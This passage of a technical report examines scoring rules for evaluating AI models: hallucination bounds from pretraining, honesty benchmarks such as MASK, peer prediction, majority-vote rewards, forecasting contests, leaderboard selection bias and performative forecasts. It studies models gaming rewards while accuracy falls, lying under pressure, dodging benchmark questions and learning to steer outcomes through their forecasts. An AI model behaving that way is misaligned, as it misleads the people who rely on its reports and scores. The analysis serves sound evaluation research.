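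The proof allows any answer the grader passed to be right or wrong. In practice, some errors are easy to spot, such as an empty answer, but a person spots them using information that isn't in the grader's marks. Moya and colleagues therefore propose audits, in which someone determines whether each answer in a sample of passed answers is correct. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a training correction based on audits reversed the fall.

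Even a small audit can give a useful estimate. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen passed answers turn out to be wrong, an estimated 20% of all passed answers are wrong, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

Using another language model as the auditor is cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models marked 84 cases that another automated judge had got wrong, and they repeated 81, 80 and 81 of the errors. Possibly the criterion's text pointed clearly to one answer and the human label gave another, so some of these "errors" may be problems with the labels. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

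### Pretraining and facts that the text never states

Pretraining is the largest case of a proper score applied to an outcome other than the truth. The logarithmic score rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the recorded outcome is what a text says, whether or not it is true. If most texts about broken mirrors go on to mention bad luck, the model scores best by predicting bad luck.

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing text generation with a classification task. Take an equal mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and random false ones. Use the language model to classify them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of valid ones, the model generates false statements at a rate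 of at least

2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining should make δ small, because if the model gives these statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would improve its logarithmic score.

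Birthdays show why misclassification can be unavoidable. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It therefore classifies such dates no better than chance, with an expected error rate of one half. Doubling this gives 1, so the bound on false statements is roughly the probability of an unseen birthday coming up.

Kalai and colleagues estimate that probability with a method Alan Turing devised. The chance that the next example will be new is close to the share of examples so far that appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may well have memorized the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

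For N training examples, the full bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a once-seen share of 20% and δ = 0, it gives about 19% for a billion examples but only 8% for a million. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, a simple predictor nearly achieves the bound. It memorizes every answer it has seen and spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates for everyone else.

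The bound holds even if "I don't know" is common in the training text. A calibrated text predictor gives this answer to a question about as often as the text does, whether or not it has seen the correct answer. To avoid errors, it would have to abstain more often on facts it has not seen, which would make it a worse predictor of the text.

The theorem makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors.
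- The model faces the same distribution of questions as in training.
- Each fact is random, independent of the others, and written in only one way.

Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data or a different distribution of questions to make the problem worse. Independence is the more restrictive assumption, because it excludes facts that a model could infer from other facts. For example, a model that has learned addition can correctly add two large numbers even if their sum never appeared in training. The bound is also uninformative about facts that the text repeats often, such as the capitals of countries.

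Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on facts about films. As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The once-seen share alone would suggest a larger increase, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

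### Whether later training can remove these errors

Developers don't release models straight after pretraining, and later training can teach a model to abstain, even if this makes it a worse predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, the models that pretraining produces. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Later training can also change calibration, as it did for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after later training largely because benchmarks reward guessing, so they propose open rubrics.

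The theorem allows a model to avoid falsehoods and still report its confidence honestly. When Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", they mean calibration as a predictor of text. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. If it picks a date at random and states it as fact, it will almost certainly be wrong. It could instead abstain, or give the date with a confidence of about 0.3%, which would be perfectly calibrated.

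Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study models that give some probability to statements absent from the training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, such a model will very probably produce falsehoods whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone can't prevent this. Miscalibration helps only if it stops the model from making statements it has not seen. That requirement is too strict for models that can reason, because the assumptions make a correct deduction no more likely to be true than any other unseen statement.

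Miao and Kearns tried a milder form of deliberate miscalibration. They repeated as little as 5% of the training data so that the model favoured facts it had learned well. This cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested.

### Honesty and accuracy

A model can also report honestly and still be wrong. If it has learned a popular misconception and sincerely gives the false claim a probability of 0.95, it will score poorly under a proper scoring rule when the outcome is recorded correctly, because its belief is false and not because its report is dishonest.

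Truthfulness scores can't separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to say what the model believes. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The first has true beliefs about 62 of them and always says what it believes. The second has true beliefs about 80, but under pressure it contradicts its belief on 30% of the questions, whether the belief is true or false. It gives 56 true answers by stating true beliefs and 6 by contradicting false ones, so it also scores 62%. More knowledge would help the first model, while the second would improve most by saying what it already believes.

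Belief-consistency benchmarks are meant to distinguish lies from mistaken beliefs. The best known is MASK, which CAIS and Scale AI released in 2025. A tester puts the model in a situation that encourages a false statement, such as working as a spokesperson for a company with something to hide. In separate conversations, the tester asks neutral questions about the same fact to elicit the model's belief. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and the belief is checked against the facts to measure accuracy. In the original tests, larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

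This design can show that pressure changes a model's statements about a fact, and that the false statement was not simply due to ignorance. It can't show what the model believes, because the answers to the neutral questions are reports too. A model that gives the same false answer in both settings looks honest but mistaken. A model whose answers vary with small changes in wording could look dishonest, so testers have to check that its neutral answers are stable. Kumaran's results on stated confidence are another reason not to equate a model's reports with its beliefs.

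If such a benchmark counts only contradictions, a model optimized for it can score well by evading the question under pressure. It can also remove a contradiction by changing its neutral answer to match the false statement. Scoring the neutral answers for accuracy discourages this, but only on questions where the evaluator knows the truth.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Some answers are impractical or impossible to check, such as whether an argument is original or whether a long proof with no formal version is sound. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, replaces the missing outcome with another person's report.

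Suppose half of all claims are true, and two reviewers each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one of them thinks a claim is true, the other agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The evaluator treats a report of "true" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other reviewer will also say "true", and a report of "false" as a forecast of 0.32, and applies the Brier score to that forecast. If the other reviewer is honest, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.218 and a dishonest one 0.347.

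This guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if the others are honest, each reviewer does best by being honest too. But there are other equilibria. If both reviewers ignore the claims and say "true" every time, each forecast of 0.68 comes true and the penalty is only 0.102, which is lower than if both were honest.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that scores two reviewers by how often their reports match on the same claim, minus how often they match on different claims. Reviewers who always say "true" then get 1 − 1 = 0, while honest reviewers get 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Xu and colleagues' statement metric removes the benefit of generic praise in a similar way.

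The remedy fails if reviewers can see something irrelevant that they agree on more reliably than they agree on the truth. Suppose half of the claims are fluently written, fluency has nothing to do with truth, and both reviewers always recognize it. These are the average scores:

| What the first reviewer reports | Second reviewer reports an honest judgment | Second reviewer reports fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
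| Honest judgment | 0.18 | 0 |
| Fluency | 0 | 0.5 |

Each reviewer scores best by doing what the other does, so honesty is still an equilibrium. But reporting fluency scores almost three times as high as honesty, and training to maximize the score could easily lead reviewers to report fluency instead. The score guarantees that agreement reflects something about the claims, but not necessarily whether they are true.

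Reviewers can also sincerely make the same error. If two models learned the same misconception from the same text, they will agree on it and both receive credit. A third model that knows it is false, but expects the others to repeat it, scores higher by repeating it too. This model is in the same position as the one with the false answer key at the start of this report, except that it is scored against the other models' reports instead of a key.

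The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, can sometimes identify the right answer when only a minority knows it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 70% of respondents say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect only 10% to say Canberra. The other 30% say Canberra, know that the mistake is common, and expect 30% to say Canberra. The average prediction for Canberra is 16% but its actual share is 30%, so the method favours the right answer. It needs some respondents who know the truth, so it can't help if every model gives the same wrong answer.

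The closest evidence from training comes from majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and receives a reward for matching its own most common answer. This is cruder than peer prediction because it rewards plain agreement, and the "peers" are copies of one model with the same misconceptions.

Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote of its own answers can work at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right early in training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most of the model's other answers were wrong in different ways, so they correctly received no reward. But training makes the answers more alike, which removes this protection. In another study, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In a third, the model's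 accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose.

A modest amount of outside checking prevented much of this damage. One group accepted a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean confirmed it. Their models did almost as well as models trained on the true answers, averaging 35.4 across nine benchmarks in one comparison, against 35.6 for the models trained on true answers. Another group obtained true answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they chose which problems to check, but not when they picked them at random.

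## When rank, selection or the forecast's own effects change the incentive

Even when the recorded outcome is correct, a strictly proper score rewards honest reports only if the forecaster wants the best expected score and the report does not affect the outcome. A contest with a single prize changes what the forecaster wants, and a forecast that people act on can change what happens. When the best-scoring model is picked from many, its score will overstate its skill, even if every report is honest.

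### Prizes for the best score

Suppose ten forecasters predict one event, and the best Brier score wins a prize. All ten believe the probability is 0.7. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of the prize. But if one reports 0.71, that forecaster is closest to the outcome whenever the event happens, and wins alone with probability 0.7. The misreport raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001.

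The other nine can reason the same way, so the contest doesn't settle at 0.71. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 1 and three report 0. Each then wins with probability 0.1, and nobody can do better by changing their report. The reports still average 0.7, even though none of them is honest.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their proper score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In the example with ten forecasters, caring a little about winning is enough to justify exaggerating. Reporting 0.71 raises the chance of winning by 0.6, so it is worthwhile if the forecaster values the prize at more than about 0.00017 points of Brier score.

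Some forecasters do choose their submissions to improve their rank. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a data science platform. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five (quoted in Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*).

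### Contests with many events

Exaggeration is a worse gamble when there are more events. If a forecaster believes that each of several independent events has a probability of 0.7, the chance that reporting 0.8 for all of them will score better than reporting 0.7 is 0.7 for one event, 0.38 for ten and less than 0.001 for 1,000. This is why many people assume that forecasters in long contests are roughly honest.

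Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that this assumption can fail for a forecaster who is far ahead. Suppose the likelier outcome of each of 25 events has a probability of 0.8. One forecaster knows this, while the others know nothing and report 0.5, which gives them a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 0.8, she beats them when at most 8 events turn out the unlikely way, which has a probability of 95.3%. Reporting 0.65 worsens her expected score by 0.0225 but makes it less variable. She then wins when at most 10 events turn out the unlikely way, which has a probability of 99.4%.

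Monroe and colleagues prove that the best forecaster's incentive to hedge in this way persists for any number of events, but the gain in the chance of winning soon becomes negligible as the number grows. With 100 events, the best forecaster would already win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly.

They also prove that when two forecasters have similar skill and are uncertain about each other's reports, each forecaster's best report is close to the honest one. Each event then has only a small effect on who wins, so the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score on that event. They doubt that this carries over to larger groups, because each forecaster then has to beat the best of several good rivals and has a reason to take risks again.

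### Contests that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot make honesty strictly best for every possible belief if it always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes. Such a contest can produce only finitely many patterns of winners, but there are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same pattern and do equally well.

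Their solution is a lottery called ELF. If there are n forecasters and a score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster can't influence the others' scores, so honest reporting maximizes the chance of winning by maximizing the expected score. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) introduced the idea of measuring each score against the others' average in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, where they used it for payments. In the example with ten forecasters, reporting 0.71 now lowers the chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.09999, and reporting 1 lowers it to 0.091.

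ELF makes honesty optimal, but it is poor at identifying the best forecaster, whose chance of winning among n forecasters never exceeds 2/n. For independent events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins.

The number of events needed can be very large. In the earlier series of 0.2 and 0.8 events, suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities and nine know only the overall rate. The informed forecaster wins 10.9% of the lotteries and each of the others wins 9.9%. The informed forecaster's expected lead over a given rival reaches twice its standard error after about 8,300 events. In an ordinary contest where everyone reported honestly, this would take about 28 events.

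*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise by Frongillo and colleagues that adds random noise when choosing the winner. This method needs far fewer events but makes forecasters only approximately honest. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, nobody has used either method in a meaningful competition, partly because organizers dislike random winners.

WOMAC avoids the lottery by scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' reports, weighted by how well those reports predicted the actual outcomes. In the original example, the other nine reports combine to 0.7, so the tenth forecaster does best by reporting 0.7. In tests on real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that honest reporting is the best strategy covers only an idealized contest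 that scores reports against the true probabilities. Like peer prediction, WOMAC could penalize a forecaster who knows better than a mistaken majority.

### Leaderboards for language models

Developers gain publicity from having the top model, so a leaderboard resembles a contest with one large prize. But most leaderboards for language models score answers rather than probabilities, so there are no reported probabilities to exaggerate. On a leaderboard that scored probabilities on 1,000 independent questions, exaggerating them would almost always lower a model's rank. Exaggeration would be a better gamble if many outcomes depended on one event, such as an election.

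A developer can exploit luck more easily by entering several models. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could privately test many variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high.

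### The best of many models

The same bias occurs with a strictly proper score and honest models. Suppose a developer evaluates models on 1,000 questions, and the Brier penalty has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. The standard error of a model's average score is then 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.0063. Among 1,000 equally good models with independent, normally distributed errors, the luckiest will on average score 3.24 standard errors, or about 0.02, better than its true score. That is more than twice as much as knowing every true probability improved the score in the earlier example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, which was 0.009.

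Models tested on the same questions usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias. If an unusual run of outcomes hurts every model equally, it doesn't help any of them to win. Only the part of the error that differs between models matters, so a correlation of ρ multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between errors | Bias, best of 10 models | Bias, best of 1,000 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
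| 0 | 0.0097 | 0.0205 |
| 0.5 | 0.0069 | 0.0145 |
| 0.9 | 0.0031 | 0.0065 |
| 0.99 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are very similar, which helps explain why researchers could reuse the same test images for years. Similarity does not rule out real progress, since two models that agree on 85% of images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 points.

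Selection also finds better models when the candidates differ in quality. If the true scores vary as much as the independent errors do, about half of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias on public leaderboards. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again, and check how far the new winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the result to the benchmark's actual size. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Those seven increases may still be real, because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too.

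The most direct solution is to score the chosen model on fresh questions. Its score on 1,000 new questions has no selection bias, although the standard error is still 0.0063. This works only if the developer chooses the model before seeing the new scores. A developer who tests the ten best models on the new questions and publishes the best result reintroduces the bias. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this bias on its own, because it arises by chance even if nobody has studied the questions.

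### Automated search over training recipes

Coding agents can now generate and test variants faster than human researchers. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents worked in a loop much like the one Askarbekuly and colleagues studied, and improved all three starting training recipes. The evaluator controlled the measurements, which makes it harder for agents to tamper with a score but doesn't prevent them from keeping a change that scored well only by chance.

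Such a search is also adaptive, meaning that each result influences what the agent tries next. The agent can therefore gradually fit the quirks of one validation set, as *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes, and its reported performance can in principle differ greatly from its true performance.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this gap for a simpler kind of search. Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions in each round, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version. When the program used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These scores were accuracies, but the same statistics apply to averages of a proper score.

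Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the bias. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. A change that actually lowers accuracy by one standard error still looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured effect is on average about 1.5 standard errors too favourable.

Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on questions that the search never used. With 64 such questions, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Better measurement didn't reliably improve choices. Two stricter rules for accepting changes, one of which required confirming each winner on a second set of questions, did no better over whole runs than accepting every apparent improvement.

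The bias can affect attempts to measure it. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, in which agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final submissions by test score instead of validation score. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the submissions were chosen and graded on the same test data.

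### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a forecast of heavy traffic can keep drivers at home. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Suppose that reporting q makes an event happen with probability

f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Only a report of 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people react to it. The expected Brier penalty is the squared error plus the variance of the outcome, and both now depend on the report:

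| Report | Resulting probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q), so the only accurate report has the worst expected score. Reporting 0 or 1 adds 0.04 to the expected score for inaccuracy but subtracts 0.09 by making the event more predictable. Both reports have the same expected score, even if the event is a disaster and reporting 1 makes it four times as likely as reporting 0 does.

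Whether a trained model would learn to steer outcomes depends on the training. If each update treats past outcomes as fixed, it moves the report towards the observed frequency. A report that started at 0 would move to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and eventually approach 0.5. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that several training methods of this kind lead to self-consistent reports. But a model that considers the effects of its reports could learn to steer outcomes. Selection could also favour steering, because a developer who deployed several models and kept the one with the best Brier score would keep a model that always reported 1 over one that reported 0.5.

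### Why another proper rule does not solve the problem

In the notation used earlier for proper rules, where G is the convex curve of the best expected rewards, a report of q now has an expected reward of

G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q).

At a self-consistent report, f(q) = q. Raising the report slightly changes the expected reward at a rate of G′(q) × f′(q), so the forecaster can gain by raising or lowering it unless the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there. Under a strictly proper rule, G can be flat at only one probability. Reporting that probability can still be a poor choice, since the Brier score's G is flat at 0.5, which was the worst report in the example.

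Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every self-consistent probability strictly between 0 and 1, the world could react to forecasts in a way that makes a different report better. They also show that if this reaction is a random smooth function of the report, then under fairly mild conditions the best report is almost never a self-consistent one between 0 and 1.

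They limit the damage with a bound on the error, which is the distance between the best report and the resulting probability. For a yes-or-no event, the error is at most

|f′(q)| × |G′(q)| / G″(q).

For the Brier score, this bound is |f′(q)| × |q − 0.5|, which is at most half the absolute slope of f at q. For example, if f(q) = 0.36 + 0.4q, the self-consistent report is 0.6, but the report with the best expected score is 0.8, which makes the event's probability 0.68. The error is 0.12, which equals |f′(q)| × |q − 0.5| at q = 0.8.

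A designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a rule with a small enough ratio of G′ to G″. If G(q) is the exponential function e^(60q), the best report in the original example is 0.525, and the resulting probability is 0.515. But the same small misreport then lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2, so training on this rule would do little to make a model precise near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly small error has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in all cases.

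In their simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulations used random linear reactions, so the result is weak evidence of how large the error would be for real forecasts.

When a forecast affects the outcome, even an honest forecaster may have to choose between several self-consistent forecasts, each of which would match the resulting probability if published. In one example, the probability of a bank run depends on a newspaper's forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The exponential rule would favour the forecast near 0.9, which makes a bank run likely.

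### Scoring forecasters against each other

A forecaster can avoid some of these effects by predicting what would happen after each possible action, so that the prediction no longer depends on how people react. But the forecasts may still influence which action people choose. Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability 0.5 and an alternative with probability 0.25, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the better treatment and 0.25 for the alternative, the doctor chooses the alternative and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. The false forecast is never checked against an outcome because the doctor doesn't use the better treatment.

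*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes giving each of two or more forecasters its own score minus the average score of the others, as ELF does before its lottery. No forecaster then gains an advantage by making the outcome easier to predict, because that helps them all equally. If one forecaster lies about the better treatment and another tells the truth, a doctor who uses the highest forecast for each treatment will choose the better one. The liar then expects to score 0.09 less than the truthful forecaster.

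This also works in the example with f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. Suppose the event depends on the average of two forecasters' reports, and one reports 0.5. The other now does best by also reporting 0.5, and expects to lose by 0.1 if it reports 1.

Hudson's main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In toy experiments, training on these relative scores improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. It is less clear how well the method would work for models that have different information or share blind spots.

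### Removing the reward for predictability

Another approach is to score only the squared error and leave out the variance. An evaluator can't do this with a single outcome, but Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to do it when the same forecast applies to several independent outcomes. If a share s of n outcomes happen, the penalty is

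(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this penalty equals the squared difference between the report and the resulting probability, and two outcomes are enough to calculate it. In the original example, reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.04 and reporting 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0, so the self-consistent report is now best. This could work for a default rate that a bank applies to many similar loans, but not for a single election, which has only one outcome. If several reports are self-consistent, they all have an expected penalty of 0, and the forecaster can still choose between them.

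Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tries to remove that choice by having the forecaster report a set of probabilities. Readers may narrow the set and act on any part of it, and the set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from their doing so. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the forecaster has nothing to choose.

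For simple questions in which higher forecasts make the event more likely, a version limited to intervals gives the range from the event's probability without any forecast to the value that repeatedly correcting the forecast would reach. If the event in the original example has a probability of 0.2 when nobody publishes a forecast, the range is 0.2 to 0.5.

Heitzig prefers reporting an interval to asking how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. That question has a single answer, 0.2, but it applies to a situation the reader is no longer in. If the reader acts on that answer, the probability becomes 0.32. But proper scoring rules are hard to design for forecasts that are sets, so a developer would need some other way to make sure that a model reports the right interval.
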